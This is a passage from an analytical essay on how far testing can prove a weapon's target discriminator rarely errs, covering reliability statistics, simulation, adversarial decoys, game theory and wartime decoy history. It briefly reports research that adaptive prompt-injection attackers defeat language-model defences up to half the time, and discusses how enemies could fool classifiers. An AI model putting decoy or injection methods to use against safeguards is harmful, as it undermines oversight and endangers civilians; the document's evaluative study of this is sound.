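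After a clean test, testers cannot calculate ρ for failures because there were no failures to compare, so they have to justify whatever value they use. They can look at how the discriminator's scores vary within and between scenes, or use a value from an earlier system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the dependence itself as uncertain. In its model, the chance that a run fails may depend on whether the previous run failed, and the assessor states how confident they are that such a dependence exists.

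It also matters what counts as one observation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by a car's safety monitor as one observation, however many camera frames went into it. They add that successive decisions are still linked, so they are at best approximately independent. For a weapon, the natural unit is probably the encounter, meaning all the sensor data the discriminator receives about one object on one pass.

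### Limits found in aircraft software and self-driving cars

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered the same problem in flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

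Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could do better by fixing each bug as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after one fix to under 0.1 per cent after six. A line fitted through those points suggested the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

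*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which update a stated prior belief as evidence comes in. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failure has a probability of *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving a further time *t*, so it has an even chance of surviving another *t*₀. A discriminator that has gone 3,000 attacks without a false engagement therefore has about a 50 per cent chance of at least one in the next 3,000. At the tempo of the US campaign against Iran, those 3,000 attacks would take about nine days.

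A developer can't establish a very low error rate by multiplying the error rates of two separately built classifiers. If each errs once in 1,000 attacks and the weapon fires only when both agree, multiplication gives 1 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs did improve reliability, but by much less than multiplication implies. Some inputs are harder than others, as a lorry carrying a long pipe is for any tank classifier, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

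People sometimes overstate these results. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini complained that others had credited them with a fixed ceiling of about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, which they never proposed. The reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for. A limit of 1 false engagement in 1,000 attacks is also far less demanding than one failure in a billion missions. Butler and Finelli themselves made an exception for systems that need to respond only rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. A missile's discriminator might qualify, since it may make only one important decision per flight and can process a stored scene in a fraction of a second. Testing such a system takes little computing, and the main difficulty is obtaining thousands of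 independent, realistic scenes with known ground truth.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars, using the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

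Showing that a machine makes fewer errors than people takes far more testing than showing that its error rate is below a fixed limit. If self-driving cars were really 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of proving it would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. The trial would be longer still if the cars were closer to the human standard. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, and pointed out that this made their figures optimistic, because officials only estimate the rate and it changes over time. This problem is worse for comparisons with soldiers, because nobody has properly measured their error rate.

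Their figures for more common events were lower. Showing a 20 per cent improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

### How far prior belief can shorten a test

The formulas so far leave out everything engineers know before the first trial, such as component test results or the record of similar systems. An ordinary Bayesian analysis could include this knowledge, but the assessor would have to state a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody knows enough to do that, so the assessor would have to invent some of the details, and these can determine the answer when the test has few or no failures.

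Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, let the assessor state a partial belief, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε". Infinitely many complete prior beliefs fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test, and reports that figure. For *n* clean trials, a prior confidence θ in the goal and a claimed limit *p* that is looser than ε, the guaranteed confidence is

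> θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

The worst case assumes that the system either exactly meets the goal or is only just worse than the limit, because those are the safe and unsafe systems that are hardest to tell apart using failure-free trials.

For the RAND problem, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident before testing that the vehicles meet that goal needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. An assessor can apply the same formula to a weapon with a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a goal of 1 in 100,000.

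| Prior confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean trials needed to claim 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 755 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 10% | 5,191 |
| Standard formula, no prior belief | 2,995 |

Strong prior belief thus reduces the number of trials needed by about three-quarters, but it is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for judging a development process by its record: after *n* successes in *n* attempts, an observer who began with no knowledge of the process should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90 per cent this way, a manufacturer would need to have built eight earlier discriminators and established that all eight met the 1-in-100,000 goal. Few manufacturers have even one such discriminator. Conventional verification might justify 90 per cent confidence in a simple safety device that blocks attacks outside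 a marked area, but justifying it for a neural network that recognises tanks would be difficult.

The saving also depends on a record without failures. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative method required 79 billion miles, while the classical calculation required 5 billion. No number of failure-free trials can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about failure rates below it.

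Salako and Muhammad extended the method to classifiers that make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. Distinguishing between them made no difference while the record stayed clean, but it could matter enormously after a single failure. Suppose the log identifies that failure as a false alarm. The assessor's stated beliefs may leave open the possibility that a good classifier would almost never make a false alarm, only misses. On that view, one false alarm rules out a good classifier, and no later run of successes can restore confidence. To recover, the assessor needs evidence that even good classifiers make each kind of error at some minimum rate. An assessor whose log recorded only "failure" regained confidence after a finite number of trials, but only because the log omitted the type of error. A weapons trial that recorded false engagements, wasted engagements and missed targets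 as one "error" would lead to the same unjustified optimism.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much evidence from one city counts in another. After 69 million clean miles in the first city, a developer who is 99 per cent confident that the second is no more dangerous still needs about 19 million more miles there. At 80 per cent confidence, the developer needs about 170 million, more than the first city required, because the strong prior belief applied only to the first city. They use the same calculation for a new software version, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results only for the version that produced them.

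### What driverless fleets have shown

Driverless taxis have since covered nearly the distance in RAND's first calculation. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Over that distance its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Crashes with serious injuries or worse fell by 95 per cent. Differences that large are well beyond chance, so real mileage was enough to settle the question for injuries, as Kalra and Paddock thought it could be.

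But at the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would therefore give just under 95 per cent confidence that the cars were no worse than human drivers. If there were one death, reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 435 million miles.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the main finding, though with a smaller effect. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study counted different events from Waymo's own analysis, so the two percentages need not match. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin differed from the average. By March 2026, Austin accounted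 for only about 16 million of the roughly 220 million miles that Waymo listed by city, so a poor result there would barely change the overall result.

The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and a number of Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, adds that the sudden wave of failures appears to have overwhelmed the company's remote operators. Many millions of miles of driving had evidently not prepared the cars for traffic lights failing across much of a city. Statistically, the stopped cars were a single cluster, since they all failed for the same reason on the same day.

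A weapons programme could not easily copy this way of gathering evidence. Waymo collected its miles largely by carrying passengers, with limited harm when something went wrong. An army that measured its false-engagement rate in use would have to count the people it had hit by mistake. It could, however, fly the discriminator unarmed over busy roads in peacetime and record what it would have attacked. That would test it cheaply on large numbers of civilian vehicles, though not in wartime conditions.

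### Getting more from fewer trials

Engineers have several ways to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by ordinary sampling. Each one replaces trials with an assumption, so the estimate can be no more reliable than that assumption.

**Importance sampling** tests the dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of meeting case *x* in use and *g*(*x*) the probability of choosing it for the test. The estimated failure rate is

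> (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) *f*(*x*ᵢ) / *g*(*x*ᵢ),

where *I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the system fails on case *i* and 0 if it does not. The ratio *f*/*g* gives little weight to a failure that the testers went out of their way to provoke.

In a hypothetical case, 1 civilian lorry in 10,000 carries a long pipe on its roof, and the discriminator mistakes half of those lorries, but no others, for tanks. Its true rate of false engagements is 1 in 20,000 lorries. A random sample of 1,000 lorries would probably include none with pipes. If the testers instead put pipes on half of their 1,000 lorries, they weight each of those 500 by its real frequency divided by its test frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The discriminator will mistake about 250 of the 500 for tanks, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. The standard error is about 5 per cent of the estimate. Random sampling would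 need nearly 7 million lorries for the same precision.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks. The discriminator made no mistakes with the 500 lorries that carried no pipe, but by the rule of three this gives an upper bound of only about 1 in 167 on its error rate for ordinary lorries. Some other rare feature, such as a crane arm, could be causing errors that the test missed. Importance sampling measures only the failures that testers already know to look for, and it needs a correct value for *f*. If pipes are ten times as common as the testers thought, the errors they cause are also ten times as common. Salako and Muhammad note that such approaches typically depend on complete prior beliefs, detailed data or validated simulation models.

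**Multilevel splitting** estimates the probability of a rare failure from near misses. Suppose a simulated weapon approaches a bus and its tank score must pass four levels before it attacks. The testers run 1,000 approaches and find that 1 in 10 reaches the first level. They copy the simulations that got that far, restart them with new random variations in light and angle, and see how many reach the second level. If the fraction is 1 in 10 at every level, the estimated probability of an attack is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The method needs 4,000 runs, 1,000 per level, while simple simulation would need about 280,000 for the same precision.

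The method works only if failures develop gradually, so that a high score is a step towards an attack. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software tends to fail on particular, unobvious combinations of events rather than under an identifiable stress that builds up. If a classifier jumps from "bus" to "tank" when the sun catches one window, there are no intermediate scores for the method to use.

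**Adaptive stress testing** uses a search algorithm to choose disturbances that might make a system fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to find near-collisions in simulations of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The algorithm varies conditions such as sensor noise and the other aircraft's movements. It earns a reward for causing a failure and loses points for using unlikely events, so it tends towards the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. This gives engineers specific failures to fix, but not an overall failure rate. A search that finds no failures is reassuring only if the algorithm could have found one that existed and the list of disturbances was complete.

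**Extreme-value extrapolation** uses the margin by which the system got each case right. Testers record every civilian vehicle's tank score, even when it is far below the firing threshold, and fit a curve to the highest scores. For many kinds of data, the distribution above a high level *u* roughly follows the generalised Pareto form, in which a score above *u* also exceeds *u* + *y* with probability (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ). σ sets the scale, and ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out.

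Suppose that 100 of 10,000 civilian vehicles score above *u*, that σ is 0.5 and that the firing threshold is 4 points above *u*. If ξ is 0, the estimated rate of false engagements is about 1 in 300,000. If ξ is 0.2, it is about 1 in 12,000. With only 100 scores in the tail, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data can barely separate those two values. At ξ = −0.2, the formula gives a rate of zero. The extrapolation also assumes that the same process produces the extreme scores and the moderately high ones. This assumption might fail if, for example, the moderately high scores come from family cars in poor light and the scores above the firing threshold come from combine harvesters.

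Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models, which matters if a general-purpose model acts as the discriminator. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small models would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when the chance was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They established the true rates with about 4 billion random samples, then gave each method only about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best, followed by methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both beat simple sampling. But the models had at most four layers, and Wu and Hilton specified the distribution of inputs exactly, which nobody can do for the scenes and messages in a war.

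*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method for larger models. The researchers estimated the probability that each of many queries would produce a harmful response. The highest probability rose in a regular way as the number of queries increased, so they could fit the trend on a small set and project it to a much larger one. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. A discriminator could be tested similarly by showing it several thousand scenes, measuring its probability of wrongly answering "tank" for each, and projecting the highest probability among several million. The projection assumes that the later scenes come from the same source as the first ones.

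### How far a simulator can be trusted

Most of these methods need far more runs than an army could perform with real weapons, so they depend on simulation. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020 and driven about 20 million on real roads. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in their retrospective that cheap computing had eased the old limit on test length. Doubts about the test set-up and the method of judging each answer then became more important.

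To validate a simulator, testers run a live trial, recreate the same scenes in the simulator, and compare the results case by case. Matching average failure rates are not enough, because a simulator and a real seeker could each fail on 2 per cent of scenes without sharing a single failure. It is better to compare the raw sensor data as well as the verdicts, and to write down the simulator's prediction before each live trial so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit the result.

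Such a comparison limits how low a failure rate the simulator can establish. Every real failure either also occurs in the simulator or does not, so

> real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of real failures that the simulator misses.

Suppose 10 million simulated attacks produce no false engagements, and 300 live trials show no disagreement with the simulator. The rule of three then bounds the first term at about 3 in 10 million, but the second term could still be as high as 1 in 100, and so could the real failure rate. Another billion simulated attacks would not lower that bound. Lowering it would take more live trials or a convincing physical argument that the simulator cannot be wrong in ways that matter. Such an argument may be possible for a missile's flight or an engine's heat, but it is much harder to make for a neural network, which may respond to textures that the simulator's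 programmers never thought important. In Cummings's crash data, self-driving cars braked for obstacles that did not exist, and failures of that sort could fall into the second term.

Errors in ground truth also limit how low a failure rate a test can prove. If the people labelling the test scenes mistake 1 object in 500, and the discriminator tends to make the same mistakes, the test will count as correct errors that are more common than the 1 in 1,000 rate it is supposed to prove. Rechecking the apparent failures will not reveal these errors, because they were scored as successes.

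A simulator is still useful for finding failures, and testers can confirm each one with a single live trial. They can also use the simulator to decide where to concentrate expensive live trials.

All of these methods, from the rule of three to the forecasts for language models, assume that the test cases come from known operating conditions, or that testers can reweight them to match. In the lorry example, the testers relied on a figure of 1 pipe per 10,000 lorries. They could reasonably measure that rate if the people loading the lorries knew nothing about the weapon. If an enemy learned what pipes do to the discriminator and fixed one to every lorry in the district, the rate of false engagements would rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2.

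## Why an enemy's choices break the average

Suppose a discriminator gives the wrong verdict on 0.1 per cent of ordinary objects but on 30 per cent of decoys of one particular design. If those decoys make up 1 per cent of the test cases, the measured error rate is

> 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30% ≈ 0.4%.

If decoys make up 60 per cent of the objects on the battlefield, the same calculation gives 18 per cent. The enemy changed the result just by adding decoys, without using a new trick and without any change in the discriminator.

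A larger test with the same mix would not have revealed the problem. A million cases with 1 per cent decoys would place the error rate between about 0.39 and 0.41 per cent, but that estimate would not apply to a battlefield with a different share of decoys. Reporting the two rates separately helps, because anyone can then recalculate the average for any share. But a test of 3,000 cases would contain only about 30 of these decoys, and 9 errors in 30 are consistent with a true rate between 15 and 49 per cent. Testers also can't report a rate for a decoy design they didn't think to include.

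### An enemy who knows which cue matters

The enemy chooses the kind of deception as well as the amount. Suppose the discriminator can rely mainly on an object's heat (cue A) or its movement (cue B), and the enemy can fake either cue but not both at once. The table gives invented error rates.

| Discriminator relies on | Enemy fakes A | Enemy fakes B | Average if the enemy fakes each half the time | Worst case |
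|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2% | 21% | 40% |
| B | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 30% |
| A in 40% of attacks and B in 60%, at random | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |

If a test faked the two cues equally often, relying on cue B would give the lower average error rate, 17.5 per cent. An enemy who learned of that choice would fake B every time and raise the rate to 30 per cent. Switching permanently to A would be worse, because the enemy would then fake A every time and raise the rate to 40 per cent.

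The designers can do better by making the choice unpredictable. If the discriminator relies on A with probability *p*, its error rate is 5 + 35*p* per cent when the enemy fakes A and 30 − 28*p* per cent when the enemy fakes B. The two rates are equal when *p* is 25/63, or about 40 per cent. Both are then about 19 per cent, and the enemy cannot push the rate higher even if it knows *p*.

Under this method, called the minimax rule, the designer finds the highest error rate the enemy could cause with each option, then picks the option for which that rate is lowest. The enemy can reason in the same way. By faking A four times in nine, it can hold the error rate at 19 per cent whatever the discriminator does. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The 17.5 per cent error rate from the test was therefore lower than any design could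 guarantee against this enemy.

Randomising can also help beyond this example. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) shows that a random mixture can beat any fixed classifier in the worst case, provided that the attacker does not randomise too. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) considers an attacker who does randomise. In its small example, an attacker can make an ordinary classifier wrong every time, while a random mix of two classifiers is wrong three-quarters of the time. If the attacker always makes the same move, the defender can adjust and reduce the error rate to a half, but the defender cannot do this if the attacker flips a coin to choose each move.

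Randomising protects the weapon only while the enemy can't predict each choice. If the enemy learns from a captured weapon how the software makes its random choices, it can fake the right cue every time. The error rate is then 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 30, or 34 per cent, which is worse than always relying on B. The enemy also benefits when several weapons pass the same decoy. If five pass it and each has an independent 19 per cent chance of attacking it, the chance that at least one attacks is about 65 per cent.

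### The worst case within stated limits

Against an enemy who chooses, the quantity to estimate is the highest error rate that any method in the threat model can cause:

> *p**(*T*) = the maximum, over every method *a* in *T*, of the probability of error given *a* and the operating conditions *C*.

The limits in *T* are essential. An enemy with unlimited means could weld a real turret onto a bus, and no discriminator would pass.

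Testers of fingerprint readers and other biometric systems already use a measure of this kind. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), an international standard, defines an error rate for the most successful type of fake "within a given attack potential", meaning the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. Its example has ten types of fake, each presented 100 times. One system detects every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, so it averages 90 per cent. Another detects 85 per cent of every type. The first system is less secure despite its better average, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. If attackers cannot use that type, the first system is more secure.

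Testing the worst case takes many more trials. To show that each of ten decoy types causes an error no more than once in 1,000 cases, testers need 2,995 error-free trials per type, or 29,950 in all. Even a discriminator with a tenth of the allowed error rate on every type would pass all ten tests only about 5 per cent of the time. The list of decoy types is also open-ended. ISO/IEC says that it is easy to define tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint from current materials, and that error rates measured on them cannot be applied to new materials.

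The enemy's chance of fooling the discriminator depends heavily on the capabilities assumed in the threat model. Suppose that 1 in 100 new decoy designs reliably fools it. An enemy who must commit to one untested design has a 1 per cent chance of success. An enemy with a captured copy and the money to try 300 designs has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and will know which one it is. Without a copy, the enemy can field all 300 designs and watch which ones attract missiles, but that is slower and gives the weapon's owners a chance to notice.

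An enemy who can see the discriminator's score, and not just its classification, can search faster by improving a design a little at a time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which is about the misuse of AI models, notes that a red team's task is easier when it knows when and where the model's answers are wrong. The threat model should therefore also specify whether the enemy sees scores or only classifications.

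Experiments with language-model agents give some idea of how much an attacker's ability to adapt matters. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Defences that rarely failed against a fixed set of attacks failed up to 50 per cent of the time against attackers who watched the results and revised their text. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of ways to protect images from AI tools, describes a similar problem. An owner cannot change the protection after releasing the image, just as a missile's software stays fixed if nobody updates it. In both cases, success against uninformed opponents is little guide to success against informed ones.

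Even a test with adaptive attackers gives only a lower limit on *p**. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) sensibly reports the more successful of two adaptive attacks as its main result, instead of their average, but a third attack might still do better than both.

### Measuring the effort needed to defeat it

Since testers will rarely know that they have found the worst case, they may instead estimate how hard the discriminator is to defeat. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring security by the attacker's effort, as engineers measure reliability by running time. The mean time to failure becomes the mean effort to the next breach, and the chance of surviving a mission becomes the chance of resisting an attack of a given effort. Effort includes money, time, skill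 and anything the attacker learned from a different system.

The approach of Littlewood and colleagues separates how well a discriminator resists an enemy who spends a million dollars, which is a property of the discriminator, from how much the enemy will spend, which depends on the war. They called the proposal tentative and suggested starting with systems of modest security, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study.

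Smartcard evaluators use a points table to measure how hard a device is to defeat. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, number of samples and equipment that an attack requires. It scores finding the attack and repeating it separately, then adds the two scores. An attack that takes an expert more than a month to find, with restricted documents and specialised equipment, scores 15. If a layman can then repeat it within an hour with no equipment, repetition adds no points, and the total of 15 is too low for any resistance rating. If each repetition takes an expert several days with specialised equipment, the total is 27, which counts as "moderate" resistance.

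The distinction matters even more for decoys, because an army can repeat a successful design thousands of times. Suppose specialists spend $2 million finding a paint pattern that fools a captured seeker, and each painted decoy costs $500 to make. If the army makes 10,000 decoys, each costs $700 including its share of the $2 million. A report that gave only the $2 million would make the discriminator look much harder to defeat than it is.

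Time to defeat is useful mainly when compared with the time needed to fix the weapon. If the enemy needs three weeks to find a new trick, and the weapon's owners need six weeks to notice it and install a fix, the weapon is vulnerable for two-thirds of the war. If the enemy needs twelve weeks and the fix takes two, it is vulnerable for about 14 per cent of the war.

When a red team finds no successful attack, testers can report how much effort it spent, but the result covers only that much effort. ENISA says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, while an enemy in a long war may have years. ENISA allows evaluators to extrapolate to longer attacks, but only from analysis or measurements, not from intuition or success by chance.

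### What an unsuccessful search proves

A red team's 2,995 failed attempts to fool the discriminator are usually weaker evidence of reliability than 2,995 randomly chosen trials without an error. The random trials give an upper confidence bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate for the mix they were drawn from, however unimaginative the testers were. The rule of three does not apply to the red team's attempts, because they are not a sample of what the enemy will do. The attempts may also be too similar. If every one was a variation on netting, for example, they show almost nothing about how the discriminator handles false radio signals.

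A red team can still put a statistical bound on the chance that its own method will find a new failure on the next try. *STADS* (2018) applies a technique from ecology to fuzzing, in which a computer generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make a program fail. If *n* inputs have produced *f*₁ behaviours that appeared only once each, the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour is about *f*₁/*n*. With 12 such behaviours in 10,000 inputs, that chance is about 1 in 800. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when no error has appeared, this kind of estimate bounds the chance that the next generated input will expose one. But the bound applies only to inputs from the same generator, and the enemy will choose inputs in a different way.

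How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the campaign would find a serious weakness in a dangerous system, and *q*₀ the chance that it would report one in an acceptable system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result changes the odds that the system is dangerous by a factor of

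> (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

Suppose those odds were even before the search. With *q*₁ at 0.9 and *q*₀ at 0.1, a clean result reduces the probability of danger from 50 to 10 per cent. With *q*₁ at only 0.2, the probability is still about 47 per cent. The number of attempts the team made affects the result only by changing those two chances.

Kaur's formula also shows that a good search can provide more evidence than a large sample. Suppose a red team has a 0.9 chance of beating a dangerous system and a 0.1 chance of beating an acceptable one. If it fails, that single campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean trials of a passive test designed to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. A red team that can defeat almost anything is less useful. If it beats 90 per cent of dangerous systems and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure does little to show which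 kind of system it faced. This is another reason to limit the red team to the methods in the threat model.

Kaur chose these chances for illustration, and nobody knows what they would be in a real campaign against a target discriminator. Testers could estimate *q*₁ by planting weaknesses in copies of the discriminator and counting how many the team finds, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones. Without such an estimate, a clean result deserves little weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

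### What the enemy wants

An enemy that is hiding its tanks or trying to waste the attacker's missiles will use a trick more often if it works, so deceptive cases tend to be more common when the discriminator gets more of them wrong. Its average error rate in use can therefore be higher than in testing, even if the enemy never invents a new trick.

An enemy may also want to cause a false engagement because of the political damage that Senator Gallego described. Suppose 10,000 civilian vehicles pass through an area, and the weapon normally attacks 1 in 1,000 of them. The enemy hides military transmitters on 20 buses, each with 40 people aboard, and the chance of an attack on each of those buses rises to 30 per cent. The expected number of false engagements rises only from 10 to 16, and the average rate from 0.10 to 0.16 per cent, but the six extra attacks would hit buses carrying 240 people.

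The enemy may also benefit from the response. If the weapon's owners raise the threshold or withdraw the weapon after it first hits a bus, more real targets will escape. A test of decoys that imitate tanks would not measure this danger, so the threat model needs a separate list of ways to make protected objects look like targets, with its own worst-case error rate.

### Whether the cost of deception limits it

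One reply is that deception takes money and effort, so no enemy will pursue the theoretical worst case. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) make a version of this argument in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. They criticise earlier work as overly pessimistic for assuming that the attacker's only goal is to harm the defender. A real attacker also wants the attack to remain useful. For instance, a tank covered in enough netting to fool every sensor can't fire.

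In the model used by Dritsoula and colleagues, the attacker receives a reward that depends on the method chosen and a penalty if the defender detects the attack. The defender weighs missed attacks against false alarms. They found that the defender should still randomise, using thresholds based on how much each method would benefit the attacker. They also proved that the game is strategically equivalent to one in which the two sides have exactly opposite interests. The defender therefore still needs the minimax calculation, although the objection changes the values that go into it.

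In other models, the losses from deceiving rule out some deception. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (2018) includes these losses and finds that deception can succeed in some situations but not others. But the loss can be small. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, simulated a computer network with real and decoy agents, where an observer tried to identify the real ones from their behaviour. The deceptive agents misled the observer and kept at least 98 per cent of the reward they could have earned by behaving normally.

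In one of Kim and colleagues' scenarios, with one real agent and four decoys, the observer found the real agent in all 100 runs at low levels of deception and in none at a somewhat higher level. At a much higher level it found the agent in 42 runs, so more deception did not always work better. The observer used standard methods that made no allowance for deception, and the 98 per cent figure leaves out the cost of building decoys, so the simulation is a weak guide to the cost of fooling a weapon. It still shows that effective deception need not be expensive.

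Better detection can discourage deception, though not always. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) models a receiver who gets a possibly false signal and has a detector that sometimes warns of a lie. Detectors that caught more lies encouraged honesty more than detectors that raised fewer false alarms. Yet deceivers sometimes benefited from a highly accurate detector, plausibly because people trust a signal more when it has passed a good check.

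Inspection theory offers a more hopeful precedent. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) studies inspectors whose data may come from someone hiding illegal acts, and finds that an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) shows that when an inspector commits to a random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain.

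Deterrence of this kind depends on a penalty for being caught, but an enemy usually faces none when a decoy fails. Let *G* be the gain from a successful deception, *c* the cost of attempting it, *P* the penalty and *d* the chance of detection. Deception is worthwhile when (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *c* + *dP*. Suppose a $5,000 decoy could waste a $500,000 missile. If detection carried a penalty of $500,000, the enemy would stop using decoys once the discriminator recognised about half of them. With no penalty, decoys remain worthwhile until it recognises 99 per cent of them.

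Cost provides even less protection when the enemy wants a false engagement. If the enemy thought driving the attacker out of a base was worth $100 million, a $5,000 transmitter on a bus would be worth trying even with a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. The people on the bus would suffer most of the harm. The enemy might hold back out of concern for them or fear of exposure, but testers cannot measure either.

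## What decoys and camouflage have achieved in war

Armies have used decoys in many air wars since 1940. To measure their effect, someone has to count how many objects the enemy attacked, how many of those it believed were real, and how many were real. The last count usually requires inspecting the sites on foot, and armies have rarely managed to do that in time.

### British decoy fires

Britain began its decoy programme in January 1940. According to yeovilhistory.info's *Yeovil's Starfish Site, Sf42 and the Closworth Civil Bombing Decoy Site*, it used dummy airfields (with separate day and night versions), dummy factories, diversionary fires, and lights arranged to look like a town. The largest fires, called Starfish sites, imitated burning towns. The historian Peter Doyle explains in Keele University's *First study of its kind sheds new light* that the plan was to light them after a first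 wave of bombers had attacked, so that later waves would mistake them for the target.

Timing was much of the reason the decoy fires worked. Crews in the second wave expected to see a town on fire, because the first wave had just bombed one, and in the dark they had little to judge by except the glow. A big enough fire in a field would pass for the burning town, though nobody would have mistaken the field for a town by day.

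Countryfile's *This secret World War II decoy bunker in Swindon fooled the Luftwaffe* reports that an estimated 968 tonnes of explosives were dropped on 237 decoy sites, or about four tonnes per site. We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, repeats an official estimate that decoys diverted 730 raids, but adds that how well they worked is debated. The tonnage is probably the sounder figure, since the British held the ground and could inspect the craters. But the tonnage doesn't show how many bombs the decoy fires attracted. Each site was only about four miles from the town it protected, and some crews would have missed the town by that much anyway. A better measurement would have compared the sites with similar fields without fires.

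### The Scud hunt of 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from launchers on large lorries. Aircrews from the US-led coalition hunted these launchers for six weeks and reported destroying about 80. The Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993), a study commissioned for the US Air Force, found "no indisputable proof" that aircraft had destroyed any, though it allowed that a handful may have been hit.

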